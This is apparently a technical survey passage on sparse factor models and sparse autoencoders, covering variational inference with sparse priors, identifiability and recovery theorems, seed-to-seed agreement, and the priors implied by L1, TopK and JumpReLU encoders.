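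Guan and Dy (2009), in *Sparse Probabilistic Principal Component Analysis*, compared three priors for the loadings within one model: a Laplace prior in its two-level form, an inverse-Gaussian prior and a Jeffreys prior. They wanted to make it easier to see which original variables matter in a component, and they reported that the model produced a sparse PCA solution. They fitted the model with variational inference, which replaces an intractable posterior with the closest member of a simpler family. The usual family, called mean field, treats groups of unknowns, such as the loadings and their variances, as independent of each other.

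Mean-field updates replace the squared point estimate used in EM with the expected square of the coefficient, $E[\beta^2]=m^2+s^2$, where $m$ and $s^2$ are its approximate posterior mean and variance. For the Jeffreys prior, the penalty becomes $1/(m^2+s^2)$, and in the one-coefficient problem the iteration settles at $y-1/y$, which is the ARD rule with a threshold of 1. Tipping likewise noted that a variational treatment of his model gives the same variances in practice as direct maximisation. For the Laplace prior, the penalty becomes $b/\sqrt{m^2+s^2}$, which stays finite because $s^2$ is never zero, so the mean never reaches zero. For $y=0.5$ and $b=1$, the mean settles at about 0.20, whereas the MAP estimate was 0.

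Statements such as "the Laplace prior gives sparse loadings" are therefore incomplete unless they specify the method of inference. Archambeau and Bach avoided the difficulty in their gamma version by using MAP estimates of the loadings. *Dynamic fault detection and diagnosis for alkaline water electrolyzer* (2024) still uses the Laplace prior with a factorised posterior, applying it to the loadings of a monitoring model for equipment that makes hydrogen. The approximate posterior of the loadings is Gaussian, so it has no mass at exactly zero.

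Replacing the Laplace prior with a spike-and-slab prior does not help if the approximation stays the same. Spence analysed the obvious scheme, which adds an on-off switch to each loading, gives the spike a tiny variance instead of making it a point, and treats the switch and the loading as independent. In the true posterior they are tightly linked, because turning the switch off forces the loading to be almost zero. An approximation that ignores this link cannot turn the switch off without also forcing the loading to zero in the cases where the switch is on, so the switches stay on. As the spike narrows, the loadings remain dense and the results become indistinguishable from ordinary PCA.

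Spence's solution keeps the point mass and the Gaussian slab together in a single approximate distribution for each coefficient. He proved that such mixtures retain the properties that make the updates explicit, provided the components do not overlap. In a simulated genetic problem with 1,000 effects, about ten of them non-zero, the method matched the accuracy of a Markov chain Monte Carlo sampler, which explores the posterior by random steps. Each run took seconds, compared with about 12 hours for the sampler. In another simulation, with 500 observations of 10,000 variables, only 100 variables distinguished the four clusters. His version of sparse PCA separated the clusters about as well as PCA restricted to those 100 variables, and its loadings were sparse. The fit used the true proportion of relevant variables, which an analyst with real data would have to guess or estimate.

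Sampling remains common for factor models of moderate size. *Nonparametric Bayesian sparse factor models with application to gene expression modeling* (Knowles and Ghahramani, 2010) uses spike-and-slab loadings for gene data and discusses a more elaborate prior that pushes each inclusion probability towards 0 or 1. This prior is meant to make the results easier to interpret, since a biologist would rather know that a gene belongs to a factor than that it belongs with probability 0.6. It required much more computation and predicted worse, and Knowles and Ghahramani infer that the uncertainty it removed was important.

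Other designs use sparsity to choose the number of factors. *Bayesian Scalable Precision Factor Analysis for Massive Sparse Gaussian Graphical Models* (2021) starts with a large number of factors and uses a continuous prior related to the Laplace to shrink the surplus columns of loadings towards zero. Ohn, Lin and Kim (2023), in *A Bayesian sparse factor model with adaptive posterior concentration*, use a spike-and-slab prior with a Laplace slab, because a Gaussian slab shrinks large loadings too much. Their sampler represents the slab as a Gaussian with an exponentially distributed variance, the decomposition given at the start of this section. They prove that the posterior concentrates on the true number of factors as data accumulate, even when the sparsity of the loadings is not known in advance.

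This guarantee covers the number of factors and the covariance matrix, but not the individual loadings. Under this prior, a loading can be non-zero only if both its variable and its factor are switched on, so every active factor loads on the same set of variables. In the toy cell, where two processes affect separate pairs of genes, all four genes and both factors would have to be on. The prior would then favour none of the four zeros that made the loading matrix readable.

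## Theorems on when sparse factors are unique

Ohn and colleagues' guarantee does not cover the individual loadings. Several theorems give conditions under which the data determine individual loadings and factors. How useful these theorems are for neural networks depends on whether activations meet those conditions.

### Independent factors that are not Gaussian

In basic ICA, rescaling the data so that the variables are uncorrelated with variance 1 leaves only a rotation undetermined. Take two independent factors with mean 0 and variance 1, and rotate them by an angle $\theta$, with $c=\cos\theta$ and $s=\sin\theta$:

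$$u=cz_1+sz_2,\qquad v=-sz_1+cz_2.$$

The new variables are uncorrelated at every angle, so correlations cannot reveal the original axes. Fourth powers can. Let $\kappa_i=E[z_i^4]-3$, which is zero for a Gaussian. Then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(u^2,v^2)=c^2s^2(\kappa_1+\kappa_2),\qquad E[u^3v]=cs\,(s^2\kappa_2-c^2\kappa_1).$$

If $u$ and $v$ were independent, both expressions would be zero. Unless $\theta$ is a multiple of 90 degrees, the first then gives $\kappa_2=-\kappa_1$, and substituting this into the second gives $\kappa_1=0$. One factor with non-zero $\kappa$ is therefore enough to fix the axes, which is why ICA still works when one factor is Gaussian. With two Gaussian factors, every rotation in their plane leaves them independent. Some non-Gaussian distributions also have $\kappa=0$, and for those the proof uses the Darmois–Skitovich theorem: if two weighted sums of independent variables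 are independent, every variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian.

This argument does not depend on sparsity. The two factors that were always $+1$ or $-1$, for which the L1 penalty chose the wrong axes, have $\kappa=-2$. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives $\operatorname{Cov}(u^2,v^2)=-1$, because exactly one of the rotated factors is on at a time. ICA would reject the rotated axes because of this dependence. The argument also covers independent Laplace factors, which have $\kappa=3$, because they are non-Gaussian rather than because they are sparse.

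### Zeros in the loadings

Factor analysis assumes Gaussian factors, so the information that makes them unique has to come from the loadings. Frühwirth-Schnatter, Hosszejni and Lopes (2023), in *When it counts*, separate the problem into two steps. The first is to split the covariance matrix into a part due to the factors, $WW^\top$, and a part due to noise. The second is to recover $W$ from $WW^\top$. They point out that much of the literature considers only the second step.

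The toy cell fails the first step if each gene has its own unknown noise variance. Its first process has loadings 2 and 1 on two genes. With noise variance 1, the genes have variances 5 and 2 and covariance 2. Loadings of 3/2 and 4/3, with noise variances 11/4 and 2/9, give the same variances and covariance. If the process also affected a third gene, the three covariances would determine the three loadings, since $\lambda_1^2 = \operatorname{Cov}_{12}\operatorname{Cov}_{13}/\operatorname{Cov}_{23}$. In general, every set of $q$ factors must affect at least $2q+1$ variables, so one factor needs 3 and two factors need 5.

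The second step uses each factor's pivot, which is the first variable on which the factor loads. A loading matrix has generalised lower triangular (GLT) form if no two factors share a pivot. Two GLT matrices with the same $WW^\top$ are identical up to the order and signs of their columns. This is because only one factor can load on the first variable with a non-zero loading, so that variable's diagonal entry in $WW^\top$ is the square of the loading. The variable's covariances with the other variables then give the rest of the column. Subtracting this factor's contribution and repeating gives the remaining columns. For GLT matrices, the counting rule is also sufficient for the first step, except at exceptional values of the loadings.

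Frühwirth-Schnatter and colleagues also prove that every loading matrix has a rotation into GLT form. This is useful for estimation, but it makes the unique answer partly a convention. Suppose gene one belongs to two processes, with loadings $(1,1)$, the next three genes have loadings $(1,0)$, and the last three have $(0,1)$. Both factors have gene one as their pivot, so this matrix is not GLT. Its GLT rotation has the rows $(1.41,0)$, $(0.71,0.71)$ and $(0.71,-0.71)$, with one zero where the original had six. Moving gene one to second place in the list makes the original matrix GLT, with all six zeros. A biologist who used the first ordering would get a unique solution but probably misinterpret it.

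In *Sparse Bayesian factor analysis when the number of factors is unknown* (2023), the same three statisticians combine the GLT form with spike-and-slab loadings and deliberately fit too many factors. They show that a surplus factor then loads on a single variable. Such a factor is indistinguishable from extra noise in that variable, so they add it to the noise and count the remaining factors. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Factor Analysis via Marginalized Dirichlet Process Column Clustering*, Bhattacharya and Bhattacharya (2026) prove that their spike-and-slab model does not settle on too few factors as data accumulate, but only conjecture that it does not settle on too many.

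The counting rule limits the number of factors to less than half the number of variables, so this theory, like ICA, does not cover overcomplete SAEs. The uniqueness of their factors has to come from sparsity in $z$.

### Codes for a known dictionary

Suppose first that someone knows the dictionary $W$, whose atoms all have length 1, and wants the sparsest code for an activation $x=Wz$. The coherence $\mu$ is the largest overlap between two different atoms, $\max_{i\ne j}|w_i^\top w_j|$. A code with $k$ non-zeros is the unique sparsest one if

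$$k<\tfrac12\left(1+\tfrac1\mu\right).$$

The proof starts with two codes that each have at most $k$ non-zeros and give the same $x$. Their difference $d$ has at most $2k$ non-zeros and satisfies $Wd=0$. If $d_i$ is the largest entry of $d$ in absolute value, multiplying $Wd=0$ by $w_i^\top$ gives $d_i=-\sum_{j\ne i}(w_i^\top w_j)d_j$, so $|d_i|\le(2k-1)\mu|d_i|$. Under the stated condition, $(2k-1)\mu<1$, so $d_i=0$ and the codes are equal. With $\mu=0.1$, the condition is $k<5.5$, which allows up to 5 active factors.

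SAEs typically activate many more factors. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses 40 active factors out of 4,096 for 768-dimensional activations. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) uses between 32 and 128, and *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) includes a comparison with 300.

Better dictionaries could not close the gap, because coherence cannot fall below the Welch bound. The survey *Deterministic Sensing Matrices in Compressive Sensing* gives this bound as $\sqrt{(K-D)/(D(K-1))}$ for $K$ atoms in $D$ dimensions. For Nelson and colleagues' sizes it is 0.033, so even an ideal dictionary would have a guarantee for at most 15 active factors. For Peng and colleagues' largest SAE on 3,072-dimensional embeddings, the guarantee would cover at most 28 active factors, but the SAE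 activates 128. Learned dictionaries are further from the ideal. Nelson and colleagues cite earlier work in which trained SAEs often contained pairs of nearly opposite atoms. Such pairs make $\mu$ close to 1, so the guarantee covers only codes with a single active factor.

The coherence condition is sufficient but far from necessary. *Exact reconstruction of gene regulatory networks using compressive sensing* explains that a code with $k$ non-zeros is unique among codes of that size if every $2k$ atoms are linearly independent. Almost every dictionary in 768 dimensions meets this condition for $k=40$, since $2k=80$ is well below 768. SAEs that activate 40 factors may therefore have unique codes in principle. But linear independence guarantees uniqueness only when the reconstruction is exact. An SAE leaves some error in every reconstruction, and when atoms are nearly dependent, quite different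 codes can have almost the same error.

### Learning the dictionary as well

In practice the dictionary is unknown, so Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, ask when the data alone determine both $W$ and the codes. They assume that each observation is exactly $Wz$, where $z$ is $k$-sparse (has at most $k$ non-zeros), and that different $k$-sparse codes always give different observations. Given enough suitable data, any dictionary that has the same number of atoms as $W$ and reproduces every observation with $k$-sparse codes must then equal $W$ up to the order and scale of its atoms. The result does not require assuming that different $k$-sparse codes also give different observations under that dictionary.

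For $k=1$ the result is almost obvious, because every observation is a multiple of one atom. For larger $k$, observations that use the same $k$ atoms lie in the same $k$-dimensional subspace. With $m$ atoms, there are $\binom mk$ possible sets of active atoms. Hillar and Sommer's construction takes $k\binom mk$ observations from each set, so by the pigeonhole principle at least $k$ of them must also use the same set of atoms in the alternative dictionary. Those $k$ observations span the subspace, so both dictionaries share it. Intersecting these subspaces then isolates the atoms. For example, the plane spanned by atoms 1 and 2 meets the plane spanned by atoms 1 and 3 in the line spanned by atom 1.

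With randomly drawn codes, $k+1$ observations for each set of $k$ atoms are enough. A dictionary of 10 atoms with 2 active at a time has 45 such sets and needs 135 observations. For 4,096 atoms with 40 active, the same formula gives about $10^{98}$ observations, whereas Nelson and colleagues trained their language-model SAEs on 512 million tokens. The true requirement may be much lower, but this theorem cannot guarantee uniqueness for an SAE of realistic size. Real SAEs also clearly violate its assumption of exact reconstruction.

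Sparse coding of small patches of natural photographs usually produces atoms that look like short edges. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment in which the patches were first randomly compressed to half their size, and the learned atoms looked like noise. Correlating the learned codes with the original patches still recovered the edges. The codes had therefore survived the compression, but their meaning could not be seen from the atoms alone.

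### Recovery theorems for sparse autoencoders

Chen and colleagues replace the enormous data requirement with assumptions about how features occur. They model each activation as a combination of $n$ unknown features with non-negative coefficients. Each activation contains at most $s$ features, the average coefficient of a feature when it is present is not negligible, and different features have nearly perpendicular directions. Features must also occur together so rarely that, among the activations containing one feature, the share containing any particular other feature is far below $1/\sqrt n$.

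Any other factorisation that satisfies these conditions has nearly the same feature directions, or splits some of them into pieces that add up to the originals. The proof constructs a matrix that approximately undoes the mixing of features. Averaging all activations that contain feature $i$ suggests how this can work. Feature $i$ contributes to every term and each other feature to only a few, so the average points almost exactly along feature $i$.

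The co-occurrence condition is demanding. With 65,536 features, $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.4%, and a feature for tennis and a feature for sport would violate the condition by a wide margin. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached the threshold, which suggests that the threshold is real. An analyst can count how often learned factors occur together, but the condition concerns the true features, whose number is unknown. If the SAE has merged two features that always occur together, the count will not show the violation.

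Chen and colleagues also prove that a simplified training procedure finds the features. Each neuron has a fixed negative bias, so it is active only on inputs that match its weights well. In a wide enough network, some neuron happens to start better aligned with feature $i$ than with any other. It then responds mostly to inputs that contain feature $i$, and each training step pulls its weights towards the average of those inputs. After a constant number of steps, the alignment is nearly perfect.

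The theorem needs many neurons to make this luck likely, roughly $n(1/p)^s$ if each neuron is active on a fraction $p$ of inputs and the $s$ features in an activation have equal strength. For $n=384$, $s=3$ and $p=0.01$ this is 384 million, although Chen and colleagues used about a thousand in simulations of that size. They attribute the difference to interaction between neurons, which the proof leaves out: once a neuron has learned a feature, the reconstruction error no longer contains it, so other neurons learn something else. The theorem also assumes random Gaussian feature directions and roughly balanced frequencies, and it does not cover the usual ways of training SAEs.

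*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more pessimistic result for an SAE that has no biases and uses the same weights to encode and decode. If overlapping features form opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in Elhage and colleagues' toy models, the true feature directions (the columns of $W$) minimise the reconstruction error. But the resulting code, $\operatorname{ReLU}(W^\top Wz)$, can differ greatly from the true feature values $z$. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero.

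One of their examples has three features in two dimensions, at 120 degrees to each other. When the true code is $(0.7,0.5,0.3)$, the encoder returns $(0.3,0,0)$, which shrinks the first feature and loses the other two. The three directions add up to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every coefficient leaves the activation unchanged, and a perfect sparse coder would return $(0.4,0.2,0)$. The third feature is therefore lost in the activation itself, but the encoder causes the loss of the second.

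Cui and colleagues prove that recovery becomes exact and unique as each feature's probability of being active goes to zero. In that limit, an activation contains at most one feature. That feature overlaps with the others only negatively, and the ReLU removes those overlaps. "Extremely sparse" is a stricter condition than it may sound, because if each of 4,096 features is active on 1% of inputs, an average activation still contains about 41 of them. We cannot check this condition directly, since nobody can observe how many true features an activation contains.

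Nelson and colleagues call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs give nearly the same atoms and nearly the same codes, whether or not these match any true features. Their first theorem shows that stable atoms do not guarantee stable codes. For some dictionaries, any sparse encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different factors on some inputs.

Their second theorem gives sufficient conditions. The dictionary must approximately preserve the length of any code whose non-zeros lie in the combined active sets of two observed inputs:

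$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2\le\lVert Wz\rVert^2\le(1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2.$$

The active sets must also vary enough that any two factors sometimes occur apart, the coefficients must vary, and the reconstruction error must be small. Atoms and codes then agree across runs, up to errors that vanish with the reconstruction error. Two runs with the same dictionary $W$ show why combined sets matter. If their codes $z$ and $z'$ both reconstruct $x$ with squared error at most $\varepsilon$, then $\lVert W(z-z')\rVert\le2\sqrt\varepsilon$. The difference $z-z'$ is nonzero only on the combined active set, so $\lVert z-z'\rVert\le2\sqrt{\varepsilon/(1-\delta)}$.

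An analyst can estimate all these quantities from a trained SAE, but the estimates give only a weak guarantee. A standard SAE had a mean squared error of 0.166 on activations, scaled to length 1, from the small language model Pythia-160M. With that error, the simple bound allows the two codes to differ by 0.81, nearly the length of a whole code, even if $\delta=0$.

### Parents, children and the choice of penalty

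All these recovery theorems except Nelson and colleagues' assume that sparse features generated the data. Dorrell (2026) drops that assumption in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* and derives a condition that any optimum of the L1 objective must satisfy, whatever the data. Dorrell shifts each factor's values to have mean zero and scales them so that the lowest is $-1$. For every factor $d$, the vector of negative cosines between its atom and all the atoms must then be a weighted average of the scaled codes on inputs where $d$ is off.

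For example, a parent feature might represent base64 text, and a child feature might represent digits in base64 text. Whenever the parent is off, the child is off too, so the child's scaled value is $-1$. The condition then requires a cosine of 1 between the two atoms, which means that they coincide. An L1 optimum therefore cannot contain a child that is active only when its parent is.

Minimising the L1 norm can merge a child feature's atom with its parent's. Let parent and child have perpendicular unit atoms $a$ and $b$, and let an input with both be $a+b$. Coding this input with the two separate atoms gives an L1 norm of $1+1=2$, while a merged atom $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ gives $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. The optimal dictionary therefore uses the merged atom and keeps $a$ for inputs with the parent alone, so the factor for $a$ looks like "base64, except digits". If every base64 input has some such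 child, the general factor disappears and only the specific ones remain, which researchers call feature splitting. Dorrell finds that, in the limit of very wide dictionaries, splitting continues until each direction in the data has its own atom. Finding narrower factors in a wider SAE is therefore weak evidence about how the network organises its concepts.

Dorrell's conditions can be measured, and real SAEs satisfied them on their training dataset but increasingly failed them on datasets further from it. So the factors depend at least partly on the training data.

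Peng and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion from different premises. They assume that every activation is exactly a combination of at most $K$ out of $M$ atomic features, with non-negative coefficients, and that the dictionary does not shrink any $2K$-sparse code too much. If the activations also cover every combination of $K$ features richly enough, no exact dictionary can use fewer than $K$ active features, and any exact dictionary with fewer than $M$ atoms needs at least $2K$. Among exact dictionaries with $M$ atoms and $K$ active features, the atomic one is unique. The proof takes another exact dictionary with fewer than $2K$ active features and links each atomic feature to the atoms that reconstruct it. Hall's marriage theorem then shows that each feature can be paired with a different atom, so this dictionary has at least $M$ atoms.

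Real SAEs are smaller than $M$ and only approximate the activations. For these, Peng and colleagues prove that a near-optimal dictionary with $m$ atoms contains every atomic feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the total frequency of all features beyond the $m$ most common. They call this the recovery principle. The argument resembles Hillar and Sommer's but uses approximate subspaces instead of exact ones. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $1/i^2$, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows only as $\sqrt m$, although far more were recovered in simulations.

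This theorem assumes that, for any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other. Peng and colleagues give a separate, weaker guarantee for a parent and child, where the child occurs only when the parent does. The directions are not unique in this case, because one can move part of the parent's direction into the child's atom and adjust the coefficients to compensate. But the inputs on which each feature is active stay the same.

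Nobody can test the postulate directly, so Peng and colleagues tested its consequences on two text-embedding models, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 factors. About 70% of the atoms in SAEs with 4,096 factors had a match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE. Between SAEs trained on different datasets, 26% to 59% of atoms matched, compared with at most 15% for PCA. SAEs of the two largest sizes were best at recovering both parents and children in three labelled hierarchies, including places and biological species.

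These results count against the view that SAE features are mostly arbitrary. They test the atomic theory only weakly, because the constant in the theorem and the true number of features are unknown, so no particular percentage would have contradicted the theory. PCA is also a weak baseline here, since its directions depend strongly on the dataset.

The apparent conflict with Dorrell's result is largely due to the sparsity rule. Peng and colleagues limit the number of active factors but don't penalize their size, so coding $a+b$ with two atoms adds no penalty as long as it stays within the limit. In one of their examples, the factor for words beginning with "a" got worse as the SAE grew and then recovered. When they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active factors as the largest ones, the dip disappeared. Whether an SAE keeps a factor for a general concept therefore depends on how many active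 factors the analyst allows.

### Agreement between training runs

The most direct check on uniqueness is to train the same SAE twice, changing only the random seed, as Paulo and Belrose did in 2025. Chen and colleagues report that in that study the features of TopK SAEs, which keep the $k$ largest coefficients and set the rest to zero, depended strongly on the seed, while SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent. Chen and colleagues also found L1 more consistent than TopK in SAEs with about 66,000 factors trained on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Their own method was more consistent than TopK, but less consistent than L1 in three of four comparisons.

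Nelson and colleagues compared both atoms and codes between two runs. They matched the atoms one to one and computed the average cosine. For the codes, they divided the number of factors active in both runs on the same input by the number active in either. They tested TopK, a version that allows negative coefficients (AbsTopK), AbsTopK with a penalty that enforces their length condition, and a further version with a more powerful encoder. The second dataset below consists of activations from DINOv2, an image model.

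| SAE | Pythia-160M: atom cosine | Pythia-160M: code overlap | DINOv2: atom cosine | DINOv2: code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| AbsTopK | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| AbsTopK with length penalty | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Same, with stronger encoder | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

An overlap of 0.40 means that the two TopK runs on Pythia shared only about 23 of the 40 factors in a typical activation, even though their atoms matched fairly well.

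The theory explains only some of this pattern. The stronger encoder had the lowest reconstruction error on both datasets, and its dictionaries met the length condition better than TopK's did, yet its runs agreed least. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to optimisation, with training stopping at different solutions. On noiseless synthetic data generated from randomly placed atoms, runs of the same design agreed almost perfectly. The theorem may still be correct in the limit of small error, but on real activations, meeting its conditions more closely did not reliably increase agreement between runs.

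### What a unique factor may still lack

An SAE receives the activations of one layer, and these theorems cover only how those activations decompose, not how the rest of the network uses them. Suppose the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix $U$, the activation is used nowhere else, and $Uw_j=0$ for some atom $w_j$. Every training run might find this atom, but deleting it would leave the network's output unchanged. Determining whether the network uses a factor requires intervening on it and observing the effect.

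Uniqueness also does not guarantee that a factor can be interpreted. Bhattacharya and Bhattacharya applied their model to the activity of 1,213 genes in 97 breast tumours, and independent runs of the sampler recovered the same eight factors. Seven had clear biological interpretations and passed a check on whether their genes formed a coherent group. The eighth was just as reproducible but failed the check.

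Disagreement between runs is more informative in one respect, since two conflicting lists cannot both be the complete list of a network's features. Nelson and colleagues therefore call identifiability a bare minimum for some uses of SAEs, and only a proxy for finding concepts that people recognise. In their results on Pythia, changing from TopK to AbsTopK raised the code overlap from 0.40 to 0.63 but barely changed the accuracy with which single factors detected known concepts, which went from 0.909 to 0.906.

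## The priors that sparse autoencoders assume

The SAE loss function comes from a model of vision. Each simple cell, a type of neuron in the first visual area of the mammalian cortex, responds to edges and bars at a particular position, orientation and scale. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field asked whether searching for sparse descriptions of natural images would produce units with these properties.

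They took patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American Northwest and described each patch $x$ as $Wz$, with 192 atoms. The cost to minimise was

$$\lVert x-Wz\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_k S(z_k).$$

For $S(z)$ they tried $|z|$, $\log(1+z^2)$ and $-e^{-z^2}$. All three give a lower penalty to a code with a few large entries than to a code of the same Euclidean length with many small ones. The algorithm found the code that minimised the objective for each patch and adjusted the atoms every 100 patches to reduce the remaining error. After about 400,000 patches, most atoms looked like short edges, and the three penalties gave similar results. PCA on natural images had produced components that were not localised, and the vast majority did not resemble the receptive field of any known cortical cell.

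The learned atoms matched simple cells only approximately. They were on average 1.3 times as long as wide, compared with about 2 times for the cells, and they responded to a somewhat narrower range of scales. Olshausen and Field also ran the algorithm on three sets of artificial images with known sparse components, and it recovered the components each time. They could judge their atoms against cortical recordings, but someone who trains an SAE on a language model has no comparable record of the model's features.

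*Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) studies the overcomplete case, in which atoms overlap and many codes can describe the same image. The penalty has to select among these codes, so whether an atom is active depends on which other atoms could replace it. Standard SAE encoders handle this competition between atoms poorly.

### The loss as a MAP estimate

The derivation of the loss from a prior is also from 1996. Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, assumed Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate and independent factors with density proportional to $e^{-bS(z_k)}$. The negative log posterior is then the squared error divided by $2\sigma^2$, plus the penalty $b\sum_k S(z_k)$ from the prior. Multiplying by $2\sigma^2$ does not move the minimum and gives the cost above, with

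$$\lambda=2\sigma^2b.$$

With $S(z)=|z|$, the prior is Laplace and the loss is the standard SAE loss. The weight $\lambda$ determines only the product of the noise variance and the prior's rate. For example, a noise variance of 0.01 with rate 5 and a noise variance of 0.05 with rate 1 both give $\lambda=0.1$, although the typical size of a factor is 0.2 under the first prior and 1 under the second. If software averages the squared error over the $D$ coordinates instead of summing it, $\lambda$ must be $D$ times smaller for the same prior.

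Most SAEs allow only non-negative codes. The Laplace prior then becomes an exponential prior, $be^{-bz}$ for $z\ge0$, and soft thresholding loses its negative half. If the atoms are perpendicular and have length 1, the MAP code is

$$z=\operatorname{ReLU}\!\left(W^\top x-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right).$$

This formula is an ordinary SAE encoder whose weights are the atoms and whose biases all equal $-\lambda/2$. A single layer can therefore perform exact MAP inference when the atoms are perpendicular. The atoms of an overcomplete dictionary cannot all be perpendicular, so the formula is an approximation in that case.

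The principled way to learn the dictionary $W$ is to choose the one that makes the data most probable after averaging over all possible codes. Olshausen considered that integral intractable and replaced it with the integrand's peak value. Under this approximation, doubling every atom and halving every factor leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the penalty, so the atoms would grow without limit. Practitioners usually prevent this by fixing the atoms' length at 1. This constraint makes up for the uncertainty that the approximation discards, because if the algorithm kept a variance $s_k^2$ for each factor, the expected error would contain the extra term $\sum_k s_k^2\lVert w_k\rVert^2$, which would limit the growth by itself.

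Some SAEs instead add a penalty $\lambda_2\lVert w_k\rVert^2$ on the length of each atom, which changes the effective prior. Let $m$ be the average size of a factor's contribution to the reconstruction, $|z_k|\lVert w_k\rVert$. The total penalty on the factor is $\lambda m/\lVert w_k\rVert+\lambda_2\lVert w_k\rVert^2$, and its minimum over $\lVert w_k\rVert$ is proportional to $m^{2/3}$. Splitting a contribution equally between two factors then multiplies the penalty by $2\times(1/2)^{2/3}\approx1.26$, whereas with atoms of length 1 the penalty stays the same. Penalising length therefore favours using fewer factors across the whole data set, as well as fewer per activation.

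The shortcut also makes it hard to learn $b$ from the data. Olshausen warned that the estimate of $b$ might be biased towards flat priors, since these allow perfect reconstruction. In practice the analyst sets $\lambda$, so the sparsity of an SAE partly reflects that choice and is not purely a measurement of the network.

### TopK, JumpReLU and the spike

Two popular variants, TopK and JumpReLU, replace the L1 penalty. TopK limits the number of active factors to $k$ and puts no penalty on their size. This corresponds to a prior that is flat over all non-negative codes with at most $k$ active factors and zero elsewhere. A JumpReLU encoder leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. Its loss contains an L0 penalty, which adds $\lambda$ for every active factor, whatever its size.

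For one factor with reading $y$, keeping it adds $\lambda$ to the loss and dropping it adds $y^2$, so the best rule is to keep it if $y>\sqrt\lambda$, which is the JumpReLU rule. This L0 penalty closely approximates a spike-and-slab prior with a very broad slab, which also penalizes each active factor by a roughly fixed amount. In the earlier spike-and-slab example, with one coefficient in ten non-zero, a coefficient became more likely to be non-zero than zero at a reading of 2.73. An L0 penalty of about 7.5 gives the same threshold.

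The table applies each rule to one activation with three perpendicular atoms, noise variance 1 and the readings 1.5, 3 and 10.

| SAE | Cost of a code | Implied prior | Resulting code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty, $\lambda=2$ | $\lambda$ times the sum of the factors | Exponential | 0.5, 2, 9 |
| JumpReLU with L0 penalty, $\lambda=7.5$ | $\lambda$ for each active factor | Spike with a flat slab | 0, 3, 10 |
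| TopK, $k=2$ | Zero up to $k$ active factors, infinite beyond | Flat, with at most $k$ active | 0, 3, 10 |

JumpReLU and TopK give the same result here but differ on other inputs. If the readings were 8, 9 and 10, TopK would drop the 8, which is far too large to be noise. If they were 0.3, 1.2 and 1.5, TopK would keep the 1.2 and 1.5, which could easily be noise, while JumpReLU would keep none.

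*Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2026) uses a prior with a point mass at zero. It models the embedding of a document, a vector that summarises it, as a sum of contributions from topics. The number of contributions from topic $k$ follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\rho$, and the strength of each follows a gamma distribution. The factor $z_k$ is their total strength. It is exactly zero when there are no contributions, which happens with probability $e^{-\rho}$, and positive otherwise, so this compound Poisson-gamma prior is a kind of spike-and-slab prior.

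When $\rho$ is small, an active topic nearly always makes a single contribution. If the strengths are exponential with rate $\tau$, the density at $z>0$ is then about $\rho\tau e^{-\tau z}$. Relative to being off, an active factor costs

$$\log\frac{1}{\rho\tau}+\tau z,$$

which is an L0 price plus an L1 penalty. The first part compares a density with a probability, so its size depends on the units of $z$, and a MAP estimate under this prior needs a convention for the units.

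Finding the best code would require searching all sets of active factors. Girrbach and Akata present TopK as an approximation in which the encoder picks a set of fixed size. If 4,096 factors were independently active with an average of 40 at a time, the number would lie between about 27 and 53 for most activations, but TopK with $k=40$ always picks 40. BatchTopK, which Girrbach and Akata use in their experiments, limits the average number over a batch, so the number can vary between inputs.

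They also derive the L1 loss from a topic model in which the total strength $s$ is exponential and the topic proportions $\theta$ are uniform, and conclude that SAE features are themes in the data rather than directions for steering a network. The derivation depends on maximizing the density over $s$ and $\theta$ as separate variables. If the same prior is written as a density on the codes $z=s\theta$, the penalty gains a term $(K-1)\log s$, which for thousands of factors would overwhelm the L1 term. Independent exponential factors give the L1 loss directly, without a topic model. Since the loss is compatible with both accounts, we cannot use it to tell whether a factor is a theme or a mechanism.

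### The shape of a concept

The prior determines which codes incur a low penalty, but the encoder also restricts which codes an SAE can produce. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder as a linear map followed by a projection to the nearest point of some set. For ReLU the set contains all non-negative vectors, and for TopK it contains the non-negative vectors with at most $k$ non-zeros. The paper then examines which activations a given factor can be active on.

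A factor in a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can match a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates the activations with the concept from all the others. Suppose a network represents weak, medium and strong versions of a property at increasing distances along one direction. No flat boundary isolates the medium version, because the side that contains it also contains the weak or the strong version.

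In a TopK encoder, a factor is active when its value is among the $k$ largest, so its boundary depends on the other factors. Without biases, doubling an activation doubles all these values and keeps their order, so the active set depends only on the activation's direction. The encoder can then separate concepts only if they differ in angle. A TopK encoder also uses the same number of factors for every input, which suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that this number varies, since some models represent truth along a single direction but the days of the week as a circle in a plane.

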